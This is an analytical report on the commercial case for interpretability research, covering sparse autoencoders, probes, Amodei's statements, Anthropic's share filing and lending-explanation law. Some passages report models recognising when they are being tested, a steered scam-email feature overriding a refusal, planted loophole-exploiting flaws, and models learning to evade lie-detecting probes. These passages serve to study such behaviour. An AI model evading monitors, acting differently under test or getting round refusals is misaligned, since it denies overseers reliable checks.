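# The Commercial Case AI Company Leaders Make for Interpretability Research

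## What interpretability is and what a commercial case for it must show

Interpretability is research that tries to explain an AI model's behaviour from what happens inside it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has invested in it since the company was founded. In *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* (2024), Anthropic gave safety as the reason. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since said that the research will also bring a business advantage over competitors. Testing that claim requires knowing what the research can do and how it could affect a company's revenue or costs.

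### Why the code does not contain the reasons

In ordinary software, programmers write in each behaviour. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), an essay by Amodei, gives the example of a food delivery app that lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer decided it should. An engineer who wants to know why the tip button appears can search for the code responsible.

A language model, an AI system that takes in and produces text, has code too, but it is generic code for multiplying and adding very large tables of numbers. What the model does with a given sentence depends on the values in those tables, called parameters or weights. Nobody chose these values. A training process adjusted them repeatedly until the model became good at predicting text. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers only have to design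 this process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Amodei says such systems are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he borrows from his co-founder Chris Olah.

An engineer at the company can look up every parameter and watch every multiplication, and still be unable to say why the model summarised a financial document one way and not another, because the numbers have no labels explaining what they mean.

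### What researchers look at, and with what tools

Activations are the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes an input. They change with every word the model reads, unlike parameters, which stay fixed once training ends. The blog Astral Codex Ten explains activations with an imaginary network of three neurons, which are units that each produce one number. If this network processed texts about cats, the neurons' average activations might be 0.8, 0 and 0.35.

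Researchers first hoped to find one neuron per concept. They mostly found neurons that respond to many unrelated things, because a network can use combinations of neurons to store more concepts than it has neurons. In Astral Codex Ten's toy example, neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Three neurons allow only three pairs, but a hundred allow 4,950, and real networks also use larger combinations and different strengths. Researchers call this way of storing concepts superposition, and it is the main reason that studying single neurons explains little about a network.

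A feature is a pattern of activations that corresponds to a concept a person can recognise. To find features in bulk, researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network trained to break activations down into features. It treats the list of activations, x, as a weighted sum of patterns:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is the pattern for one feature, and each f measures how strongly that feature is present. Training pushes the sum to match the original activations closely, while a penalty keeps nearly all the f's at zero, which is why the autoencoder is called "sparse". Researchers hope that a handful of active features will be easier for a person to understand than thousands of active neurons. No one specifies the concepts in advance. People, or other AI models, label the features after training by checking which texts activate each one.

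The method worked on very small models in 2023. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) then applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic was selling at the time, and extracted millions of features from its middle layer. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, both in photographs and in English, Japanese and Russian text. Another responded to bugs in computer code. The set was far from complete. Amodei puts the count at over 30 million features and guesses that even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more. Anthropic thought that finding a full set would take vastly more computing power than training the model had.

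A probe is a much simpler tool. It is a classifier trained on activations to detect one property. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) describes probes as linear or logistic regression models, so a probe can be a single weighted sum of the activations, with a threshold. The builder collects texts with and without the property, records the activations, and fits the weights that best separate the two groups. Anthropic built a probe to detect whether Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, was registering that it was being tested. Astral Codex Ten reports that the probe detected this 8% to 17% of the time. Probes need little compute, but they find only the property they were trained to detect. Sharkey and colleagues also warn that probes pick up correlations, so a probe for dishonesty might respond to a topic that happened to appear in the dishonest examples.

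Steering means raising or lowering a feature to change behaviour. The best-known case is Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic put online for 24 hours in May 2024. Researchers changed the model's activations directly, holding the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at a high value while the model ran. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), a user who asked how to spend $10 would be told to drive across the bridge and pay the toll, and a request for a love story produced a tale about a car longing to cross it on a foggy day. Anthropic stressed that it had not added a hidden instruction telling the model to play a bridge or retrained it on bridge-related text.

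The demonstration was funny, but it also tested whether the feature affected what Claude wrote. If the feature had merely accompanied mentions of the bridge, turning it up would have done nothing. Anthropic ran a more worrying version with a feature that responds to scam emails. Claude normally refuses to write one, but it complied when that feature was turned up high enough. A developer publishing as dlouapre later tried to give Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model, a similar obsession with the Eiffel Tower, and found this harder than it had looked in the original demonstration.

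All of these tools produce patterns and scores that a researcher must interpret. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a method that turns activations into sentences. One copy of the model writes a description of an activation, a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The descriptions are easy to read but sometimes wrong. One mentioned a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the input text.

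### Interpretability, explainability and safety

Executives who talk about the value of interpretability often mean different but related things. Within a few sentences, Amodei's essay moves from setting bounds on a model's errors, to mortgage decisions that the law requires lenders to explain, to insights in biology. Each of these would involve a different product and different buyers.

Explainability is the broader aim of giving people reasons for a model's output, including by methods that never look inside the model. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan applicant. An analyst can change the stated income or the length of employment, rerun the model after each change, and report which change mattered most. Well-known techniques such as LIME work roughly this way, using only the model's inputs and outputs. The bank could instead use a language model and ask it for its reasons, but the fluent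 text it produces may not name what led to the decision. A faithful explanation names what actually caused the output. The best commercial hope for interpretability in this area is that some buyers need faithful explanations and cannot get them any other way. Buyers who need only an acceptable reason on paper have cheaper options.

AI safety work covers anything meant to keep models from causing harm. Much of it doesn't involve looking inside them, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering what goes in and out, and hiring outsiders to attack the system before release. A customer who chooses a model for its safety record may therefore be paying for the filters rather than for interpretability. Interpretability also has aims other than safety. Sharkey and colleagues list better network design and extracting scientific knowledge that a model has learned in training.

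Interpretability researchers are also divided over how ambitious to be, which affects how soon their work could make money. Mechanistic interpretability tries to identify the internal parts of a neural network and how they produce its outputs, and its most ambitious version aims at a complete account. Two of the leading corporate teams have stepped back from that aim. Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems directly. A year later Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One of its priorities is white-box monitoring, which checks a model in use by reading its activations as well as its text. Both teams chose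 their new direction for safety reasons, but it brings the research closer to something a product team could use.

### How the companies earn their money

Anthropic mostly charges customers by the token, which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) describes as a small piece of text, code or images that a model reads or writes. Individuals can pay a fixed monthly subscription instead. In the prospectus for its share sale, quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), the company calls its token sales "pay-for-intelligence" and expects them to remain the "substantial majority" of revenue.

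Large business customers supply much of Anthropic's revenue, which was $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. At the end of September, the company had more than 11,900 customers who had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, including about 250 who had brought in $10 million or more. Its five largest customers supplied roughly a quarter of revenue over the first nine months of the year.

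OpenAI leans more on the public. It took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had about 100 million paying ChatGPT customers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Even there, businesses now account for most of the revenue, by the account of OpenAI's president Greg Brockman in iXBT's Russian-language report *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), and since February the company has also sold advertising. (The two companies' totals are not strictly comparable. Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them.)

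Interpretability is not among these main sources of revenue. To affect the finances of a company like this, it generally has to help the company sell more tokens, charge more per token, win or keep a large contract, or cut costs. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, so a technique that saved 1% of that would have been worth about $90 million over those six months.

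### Four conditions for a profit mechanism

A profit mechanism is the chain of steps that leads from a research result to higher revenue or lower costs. It holds only if it meets four conditions:

1. The method works on production models, meaning the ones customers use.
2. Someone pays more, or a cost falls, because of it.
3. It beats cheaper ways to the same end.
4. Rivals cannot copy it at once.

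Suppose a packing house sells apples to supermarkets. Some apples look sound but are brown at the core, and the supermarkets send those crates back, which costs the packing house $50,000 a year. An engineer invents a scanner that can see inside an apple without cutting it. On a workbench, with clean apples and plenty of time, it finds every brown core. But the packing line moves several wet apples a second, and the scanner is no use to the business until it works there.

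Even if the scanner works, the packer gains nothing unless fewer crates come back or a supermarket agrees to pay more. Say the scanner prevents $45,000 of the returns and costs $25,000 a year to run, for a gain of $20,000. A worker who cuts open a few apples from each batch prevents only $30,000 of the returns but costs $5,000, for a gain of $25,000. The worker is the better choice, even though the scanner catches more bad apples.

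If the scanner had proved better, a competing packer might have bought one by the next harvest. Supermarkets would come to expect sound apples from everybody, and any premium would vanish, but the first packer would still save money on returned crates. This matters for claims about competitive advantage, because copying eliminates a price premium much faster than a cost saving.

Whether an interpretability method works in production depends heavily on what it is used for. Natural language autoencoders generate hundreds of tokens for every activation they interpret. Anthropic has used them to examine models before release, when a researcher can pick the passages that matter, but considers them impractical to run over every token of a long transcript. They can therefore meet the condition when used for investigation, but not when used to monitor all traffic.

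The technical record is most disputed on how interpretability compares with cheaper methods. A company that wants different behaviour from its model can rewrite the instructions or retrain it, and a company that wants to catch bad requests can have another model read the text. Astral Codex Ten judges that attempts to put feature maps to practical use, in lie detection for example, generally failed to outperform simpler methods. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) gives evidence in their favour on one task, finding that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines at steering. The simpler method is sometimes a probe, which also reads activations. When a probe beats a sparse autoencoder, the better tool still comes from interpretability, but the expensive part of the research has not justified its cost.

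Competitors can copy much of this work because it is public. Anthropic published its feature research on Claude 3 Sonnet. It also released the training code for natural language autoencoders, along with trained versions for several open models, so a competitor can start from Anthropic's code.

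## What company leaders have said, and to whom

In March 2025 Dario Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US foreign-policy think tank, that interpretability had been commercially worthless to Anthropic for years. In April he wrote in an essay that the company would try to turn it into an advantage over competitors. By October 2026 Anthropic was registering its shares for sale to the public and had to describe its prospects in a document that investors can sue over. Amodei and his company wanted something different from each audience, which affects how much weight each statement deserves.

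### A research programme without revenue

About 150 people attended the March event in person and about 350 joined online, according to CFR's transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. The council's president, Mike Froman, suggested that a cynic would call Anthropic's talk of a mission "all marketing". He asked for specific examples of how the mission affected the company's products and strategy.

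Amodei's first example was mechanistic interpretability. He said it "had no commercial value", then narrowed this to the first four years of work. He said the value was just starting to appear, "a little bit in the distance", but did not name a product, customer or date.

Amodei had some reason to play down whatever interpretability had earned, because he was listing things that Anthropic had done at its own expense. He also told Froman that the company had held back its first version of Claude for roughly six months, shortly before ChatGPT came out, and that this had "real commercial consequences". Still, a chief executive rarely volunteers that a research team brought in nothing for four years. Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI at the end of 2020, so the four years include most or all of 2024, the year of the Claude 3 Sonnet features and Golden Gate Claude. By Amodei's account, then,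 even the best-known results had no commercial value at the time.

In the same answer, Amodei called understanding what goes on inside models "a public good that benefits everyone" and said Anthropic had published all of its work on the subject. Economists use "public good" for something whose provider cannot keep other people from using it, which makes it hard to charge for. Amodei may have meant the phrase more loosely.

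Later in the conversation, Froman asked about dangers that nobody anticipates. Amodei replied that a developer can test a model in advance, and can ask governments to test it too, but that "there's no way to be sure" what it will do. He contrasted models with ordinary code, where engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. This uncertainty would become the basis of the commercial argument, but at the council Amodei treated it as a safety problem and didn't mention lost sales.

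### The commercial passages of *The Urgency of Interpretability*

Amodei wrote the April essay for AI researchers, governments and rival companies. Most of it is about the dangers of deception, misuse and deploying very capable systems that nobody understands. The commercial content consists of one paragraph on uses of AI that opacity prevents, two sentences addressed to competitors, and a brief mention that Anthropic was investing in interpretability startups.

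Amodei wrote that AI systems "are simply not used in many applications", such as high-stakes finance and safety-critical settings, because developers cannot fully set limits on how a model behaves and a few mistakes in these settings could do great harm. He argued that better interpretability could greatly improve developers' ability to put a bound on how wrong a model might be.

A model can have a low error rate without any known limit on how large its errors can be. Suppose a bank is choosing between two models for pricing loans. One misprices one loan in a hundred, but never by more than $500. The other misprices only one in a thousand, but the error could be $50 or $5 million. The first model's errors cost the bank at most $5 per loan on average, and the bank can plan for that. It can't calculate a maximum for the second model, even though that model is right more often. If interpretability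 could establish a limit on the size of such a model's errors, Anthropic might sell to buyers who don't currently use its models.

This argument assumes that buyers stay away because they can't tell how bad the errors might be. Some may instead think that the models make too many mistakes, and a more accurate model would satisfy them whether or not anyone understood how it worked.

Amodei next wrote that for some applications, the inability to see inside a model is "literally a legal blocker" to adoption. He gave mortgage assessments as the example because lenders must be able to explain their decisions. This is the most concrete commercial claim in the essay, since he identifies an industry and a reason it can't buy. The claim is also about existing law, so readers can check it without waiting for the research to advance. Amodei cited no statute, and he didn't say whether the law requires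 an explanation taken from inside the model or whether reasons produced by some other method would be enough.

Amodei ended the paragraph with science. He wrote that AI had become good at predicting DNA and protein sequence data, but that people often found the patterns hard to understand, so the predictions "don't impart biological insight". He added that recent papers had made it clear that interpretability could help. He did not say who would pay for the insight, though a drug company might buy a discovery, or a laboratory might pay for the tool that produced it.

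### The "unique advantage" and the invitation to rivals

Amodei stated a business plan most directly much later, in a list of ways people could speed up the research. He noted that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had some interpretability work under way and encouraged them to put more resources into it. "If it helps", he added, "Anthropic will be trying to apply interpretability commercially to create a unique advantage", concentrating on industries "where the ability to provide an explanation for decisions is at a premium". Any competitor who disliked this prospect, he wrote, "should invest more in interpretability!"

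"Will be trying" describes an effort that may not succeed. "Unique" means that competitors would lack whatever Anthropic was selling. The mention of explanations refers to mortgages and similar decisions rather than the broader claim about bounding errors. Amodei was using the prospect of an advantage to persuade rivals to spend money, so he had a reason to make the advantage sound large. He was also inviting them to compete until Anthropic no longer had it.

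Other parts of the essay help explain why he appealed to self-interest. He opposed making interpretability tests compulsory, at least at that stage, because it was not clear what a law should require. He preferred rules that would make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He also doubted that companies would slow down for safety's sake when so much money was at stake, and wrote in a footnote that trying to make them do so felt like trying to stop "a freight train with your toe". That left the fear of losing customers as one of the few ways to influence a competitor.

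Amodei said Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly that it would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, which means between 2030 and 2035. He did not say when the research would produce revenue, and conceded that "there's still a gap from abstract theory to practical value".

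One of Amodei's recommendations also limits how Anthropic could use the research to improve its products. He advised developers to be "very hesitant" about using interpretability readings to train models they intend to deploy, for example by penalising a model whenever a probe detects a lie. He compared interpretability to a hidden test, which is useful only while the training process can't adapt to it. A model trained this way might stop lying, or it might learn to lie in ways the probe misses, and the developer could no longer rely on the probe to tell which had happened. Anthropic could still use interpretability to find a fault and then fix it by other means.

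Amodei described an experiment in which one group of researchers deliberately introduced a flaw into a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several other groups tried to identify it. Multiple groups succeeded, and some used interpretability tools productively. Amodei did not say how much time or money the tools saved.

The trade press made the cost argument more explicit. VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook*, written for businesses that use language models, attributes to Anthropic the suggestion that interpretable models could "significantly reduce the long-term operational costs" of debugging, auditing and managing risk in complex deployments. Much of that saving would go to the customer. When a bank spends less on checking Claude's output, Anthropic benefits only if the bank then buys more, pays a higher price or stays a customer longer.

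VentureBeat also quoted Sayash Kapoor, an AI safety researcher, who considered interpretability valuable but "neither necessary nor sufficient" for making models behave safely. If he is right, customers have less reason to pay extra for a model that researchers can look inside.

### What Amodei told businesses, and what Anthropic told investors

In late 2025 Amodei made a broader claim to the business magazine *Fortune*. He said that Anthropic's commercial success followed from its basic goal of building safe AI, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). In Semafor's paraphrase, he argued that businesses want models that are easily controlled and understood, and that the same qualities are necessary to avoid disaster.

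In March Amodei had cited interpretability to show that Anthropic would spend money on its mission without getting any back, but now he was arguing that the mission brought in business. Both statements can be true, because a business customer may value Claude for behaviour it can observe from outside, such as following instructions consistently. "Understood" is also ambiguous. A purchasing manager may feel that she understands a model after using it for six months and learning where it fails, while an interpretability researcher means something much more demanding. The remark is therefore good evidence that Amodei thought safety attracted customers, but weak evidence that he thought interpretability did.

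He spoke while Anthropic was raising private funding at a $300 billion valuation. Semafor reported that the company had also hired a law firm to begin work on a possible initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Anthropic had spent $2.8 billion more than it took in the year before, so investors would want to hear that its expensive commitment to safety also attracted customers.

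Anthropic named interpretability more directly when it raised money in 2026. In *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift*, the blogger eido-askayo (2026) summarised the announcement of the company's Series H, a private funding round that spring. The money was to support safety and interpretability research, more computing capacity, and the growth of products and partnerships. The summary doesn't explain how interpretability would earn a return or how much of the money it would receive. An investor could reasonably have read the mention of interpretability as a description of what Anthropic does, and invested because of the company's sales. By Anthropic's account, its annualised revenue had passed $47 billion that May.

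In September 2026 Amodei published an essay of nearly 4,000 words calling on AI companies to pace the frontier, meaning slow the development of increasingly powerful models. A year and a half earlier he had thought such a slowdown "just barely possible", and only if compelling evidence of danger emerged. He had also argued in 2025 that extra time would let interpretability mature before the most powerful systems arrived. A slowdown might therefore help the research, but it would do so by delaying the new models that Anthropic sells, so the essay is hard to count as part of a commercial case. Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after the essay.

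### The share registration

An S-1 is the registration document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Anthropic's first, confidential draft dates from June 2026, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Reuters reviewed a draft in September, and Anthropic (2026) announced the public filing on October 26. The company had not yet set a price or the number of shares, and the registration had not taken effect.

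The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) tells investors that the company must balance their financial interests against other considerations. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company that has a stated public purpose alongside profit. Its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". That purpose doesn't specify any kind of research, so Anthropic could stop its interpretability work and argue that it was still pursuing the purpose by better means.

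The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quotes a warning from a 318-page company document: "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose". The article counts 42 appearances of the capitalised term "Company Purpose" in the document.

In *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, Wang and Soni (2026) report for Reuters that the draft filing also described the returns on Anthropic's safety investments as unclear, though "unclear" is the reporters' word. Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive" and said it had to divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety. It did not disclose how much it spends on safety research.

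That warning covers safety as a whole, so an investor could not infer from it that interpretability in particular loses money. But it is in some tension with the confidence of the *Fortune* interview. If safety work were plainly the reason businesses choose Claude, Anthropic could have given investors an attractive account of the returns.

In the draft prospectus, Anthropic wrote that it considered building "reliable, trustworthy, and secure AI systems" a collective responsibility, and believed that "the market will reward it". Its website instead describes building "reliable, interpretable, and steerable" systems. The difference in wording may not mean much, but customers care directly about the qualities listed in the prospectus. Interpretability could be one way to achieve them, though the prospectus sentence would be just as true if Anthropic used another method. If every developer shares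 this responsibility and the market rewards those who meet it, the reward may go to the whole industry, which would be very different from the "unique advantage" described in 2025.

The draft was much more definite about what drives sales. Anthropic said that new models drive customer usage and therefore revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. The commentator thezvi, who read the public version, goes further in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. In his reading, the core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. He also attributes the company's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 to a period when its models compared poorly with competitors' in practical use. If he is right, customers responded quickly to differences in capability. Safety may still have helped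 Anthropic win or keep those customers, but it didn't prevent the slowdown.

Accounts of the filing also describe opacity as a source of harm. The Straits Times' *Anthropic's IPO pitch embraces AI's promise and peril*, discussing the prospectus, includes a warning that misaligned systems, those pursuing aims their makers did not intend, could do large-scale damage through "opaque or unsteerable behaviour". Anthropic also told investors that models may recognise when the company is testing them, which it called a "significant limitation" on its ability to assess their safety. Both risks give the company a financial reason to look inside its models, but the benefit would be avoided losses rather than revenue from customers.

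### How far the statements commit the speaker

Amodei's forecast of an "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years commits him to very little. Nobody can show that it was wrong until 2035. If it is wrong, he loses some credibility as a forecaster, but no investor or customer has a claim against him.

Declared intentions commit a speaker more, but their wording can be vague. Anthropic only has to try to create a "unique advantage" to keep its word. A promise to spend part of a funding round on interpretability is easy to keep when the announcement gives no amount. The 2027 goal is the firmest intention in the essay because it has a deadline, which is the end of 2026 on a strict reading of "by 2027". But Amodei didn't define "reliably" or "most model problems", so the company has wide scope to decide whether it has met the goal.

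Amodei's appeal to rivals is weak evidence that interpretability gives companies a commercial advantage. He wanted the research for safety reasons, so he would have welcomed their investment whether or not the advantage existed. He would also owe OpenAI or Google DeepMind nothing if they spent millions on interpretability in response and no advantage appeared.

Legal disclosures bind the company more tightly than its other statements, though mainly to accuracy. US securities law lets investors sue over a registration statement that misstates or omits an important fact, so a company has good reason to list every risk it can think of and promise as little as possible. Wang and Soni counted roughly 80 pages of risk factors in the main body of Anthropic's draft, against 48 pages describing the business. SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, had used around 38 pages for risks in a main body of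 similar length. Anthropic's statement that safety returns are unclear is more reliable than an optimistic remark in an interview, but lawyers would probably have wanted a sentence like it even if the company privately expected to do well.

The public benefit purpose adds little. CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* explains that such companies must set standards for their mission and report on their progress at least every two years, but the law requires no independent audit. Shareholders can sue a board that neglects the mission if they hold 2% of the stock or $2 million worth of it. At the $2 trillion valuation that some expect for Anthropic, a 2% stake would cost $40 billion, so the $2 million threshold is the practical one. But Anthropic told investors that the law protects directors who make informed, disinterested decisions after considering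 all the interests involved. Experts who spoke to Boston 25 News for *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* thought the company had wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. A shareholder who wanted to force Anthropic to keep its interpretability team would therefore have a difficult case.

CNA reports that OpenAI's 2025 certificate of incorporation requires the board to consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests, on questions of safety and security. That could protect safety research from pressure to show a profit, but it is not a prediction that the research will be profitable.

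Amodei's claim about mortgages is different because it is about the present. If the law keeps opaque models out of mortgage lending, Anthropic has an identifiable group of customers waiting for a product. But whatever the company intended, the clearest example in the commercial case fails if lenders can already comply by simpler means.

### The profit mechanism behind each claim

Anthropic and Amodei usually stated a benefit but left out some of the steps by which it would lead to profit. The table fills in the most natural version of those steps and marks the cases where the speaker described no route to profit.

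| Claim | Source and audience | Kind of statement | Profit mechanism it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial value is visible "in the distance" | CFR, March 2025; a foreign-policy audience | Forecast | None stated |
| Opacity keeps AI out of high-stakes uses | Amodei, April 2025; researchers, governments and rivals | Claim of fact, with a forecast | Researchers set bounds on errors, cautious buyers adopt the model, and Anthropic sells more tokens |
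| The law blocks opaque models in mortgage assessment | Amodei, April 2025; the same readers | Claim of fact | Anthropic supplies explanations that satisfy the law, and lenders become customers |
| Interpretability can reveal what models have learned about biology | Amodei, April 2025; the same readers | Forecast | Researchers extract new knowledge, and someone pays for the discovery or the tool |
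| Anthropic will seek a "unique advantage" | Amodei, April 2025; chiefly rival companies | Declared intention and appeal to rivals | Anthropic offers explanations that rivals cannot, and wins contracts or charges more |
| Anthropic is investing in interpretability startups | Amodei, April 2025; the same readers | Declared intention | The startups find customers, and Anthropic's stakes rise in value |
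| Interpretable models cost less to debug and audit | VentureBeat, attributing the idea to Anthropic; business customers | Forecast | Customers save money, then use Claude more or accept a higher price |
| Businesses want models that are controlled and understood | Semafor, paraphrasing a late-2025 interview; business readers | Claim about demand | A reputation for safety wins and keeps large contracts |
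| New funding will support interpretability research | eido-askayo, summarising a 2026 announcement; investors | Declared intention | None stated |
| The market will reward reliable, trustworthy and secure AI | Wang and Soni, quoting the September 2026 draft prospectus; investors | Belief stated in a legal disclosure | Customers prefer dependable systems, whichever method makes them dependable |

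## Selling explanations where the law requires reasons

Amodei's claim about mortgages depends on what the law requires lenders to tell applicants they reject. Anthropic can profit only if lenders owe applicants an explanation that they can't give when they use an opaque model, and if interpretability can identify what actually caused the decision. Lenders and their regulators must also accept that explanation, and lenders must be willing to pay for it even though they could meet the legal requirement in some other way.

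### What a US lender must tell a refused applicant

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) is the main US law against discrimination in lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, implements it through Regulation B. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender generally must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. A lender that refuses must either give the specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them. Saying that she fell short of the lender's internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

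A lender doesn't have to give reasons for an approval, and can communicate it by providing the money. Amodei's statement that mortgage decisions are "legally required to be explainable" is therefore somewhat broader than the rule.

The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the rule, comes closer than anything else in US lending law to requiring faithful explanations. The reasons a lender gives must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. It must disclose the true reason, such as "age of automobile", even when the applicant would not understand why it matters.

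But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The notice can say "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The CFPB also advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. So a lender that knows which parts of an application led to a refusal can write a lawful notice without knowing how the model combined them. Mechanistic interpretability aims at a much deeper understanding than this.

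The commentary also covers decisions by people. When a loan officer decides, the reasons must relate to the factors in the applicant's record that the officer actually reviewed, and nobody examines the officer's brain to find them. The CFPB wrote that provision for "the person making the decision", which weakens the argument a lender might make that a language model reading a file deserves the same treatment. Adding a human or a scorecard after the model doesn't necessarily free the lender from explaining the model's decision, because when a system has several stages, the reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed.

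### The withdrawn guidance on algorithms

US guidance supported Amodei more directly when he published his essay in April 2025 than it does now. In Circular 2022-03, the CFPB (2022) concluded that lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. A lender that could not work out why its model had refused someone therefore could not lawfully rely on that model for refusals. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) concluded that lenders using AI could not pick reasons from the checklist on a sample form if those reasons did not fit.

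On May 12, 2025, a few weeks after the essay, the CFPB (2025) withdrew many of the guidance documents it had issued since 2011, including both circulars, which are listed in its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The circulars explained how the regulator read the law, and withdrawing them did not repeal the regulation or the commentary, so lenders must still give accurate reasons. But they no longer have an explicit warning about algorithms and may worry less about enforcement, which matters to a company hoping to sell compliance.

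It is not entirely clear whether the guidance has returned. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), a column for mortgage professionals, describes a "Circular 2026-03" issued in May 2026. Its number and content are so close to those of the withdrawn Circular 2022-03 that Liput may have meant the old one. The regulation imposes the same duty either way.

The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026, effective July 21. The law firm Cooley lists three changes in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, none of them to refusal notices. But one change, the removal of the "effects test", could reduce demand for interpretability. Under that test, a lender could be liable for a practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group even if it intended no discrimination, which gave lenders a reason to search their models for factors standing in for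 race or sex. Advocacy groups have sued to overturn the amendments, so the test may return.

### The European rights

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions made solely by automated means when they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The law firm Arthur Cox, in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, describes a 2023 ruling that extended this restriction to credit scores. Under the ruling, a company that calculates a score is making an automated decision if a lender or shop "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to offer a contract. The person being scored then has a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

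In February 2025, the EU's highest court, the CJEU, ruled on what this means. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the explanation must let her understand and challenge the decision. The Swiss banking-law centre CDBF writes in *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* that the company has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. (The title is a machine translation, and "need not" would be closer to the ruling.) If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

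The court would not accept a complex formula as an explanation. It suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. She might learn, for example, that she would have got the contract with one fewer unpaid bill. The company can find this out without looking inside its model. A phone company also won't spend much to explain why it refused a customer worth €120 a year.

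Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right for people affected by decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems. Leaseurope, a leasing industry association, notes that these include systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud. The affected person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision, even when a human makes the final decision. According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a compliance guide from agentliability-eu.pages.dev, the duty to explain falls on the organisation using the system. The company that built the system only has to provide, in its instructions for use, the information needed to construct an explanation.

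Lenders have little reason to buy anything for Article 86 yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed parts of the Act in July 2026. For credit assessment and similar uses, the first three sections of Chapter III now apply from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the postponed sections contain the rules that classify a system as high-risk and the duty to write those instructions for use, so a bank could argue that until December 2027 it has no high-risk system to explain. The Act will also generally not apply to systems already on the market by then unless their design later changes significantly.

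### One refusal, three systems

Ruth applies for a mortgage in the United States, and the lender turns her down. Her debt payments would have taken up 48% of her income, and she started her job eight months ago, but she has never missed a payment.

If the lender used a scorecard, it gave her points for each factor and refused her because her total of 150 fell short of the 200 needed. The commentary says the lender can select the reasons by comparing her points on each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants.

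| Factor | Ruth's points | Average, applicants who just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt payments relative to income | 20 | 55 | 35 | 58 | 38 |
| Time in current job | 15 | 40 | 25 | 65 | 50 |
| Credit card balances | 45 | 50 | 5 | 60 | 15 |
| Payment history | 70 | 60 | none | 75 | 5 |

Both methods pick out debt and time in the job but rank them differently. A notice giving those two reasons would satisfy the rule. Even a completely transparent model doesn't yield a single correct ranking of reasons, and the CFPB accepts either method, or any other that produces substantially similar results. The reasons are faithful because the decision consisted only of adding up these points.

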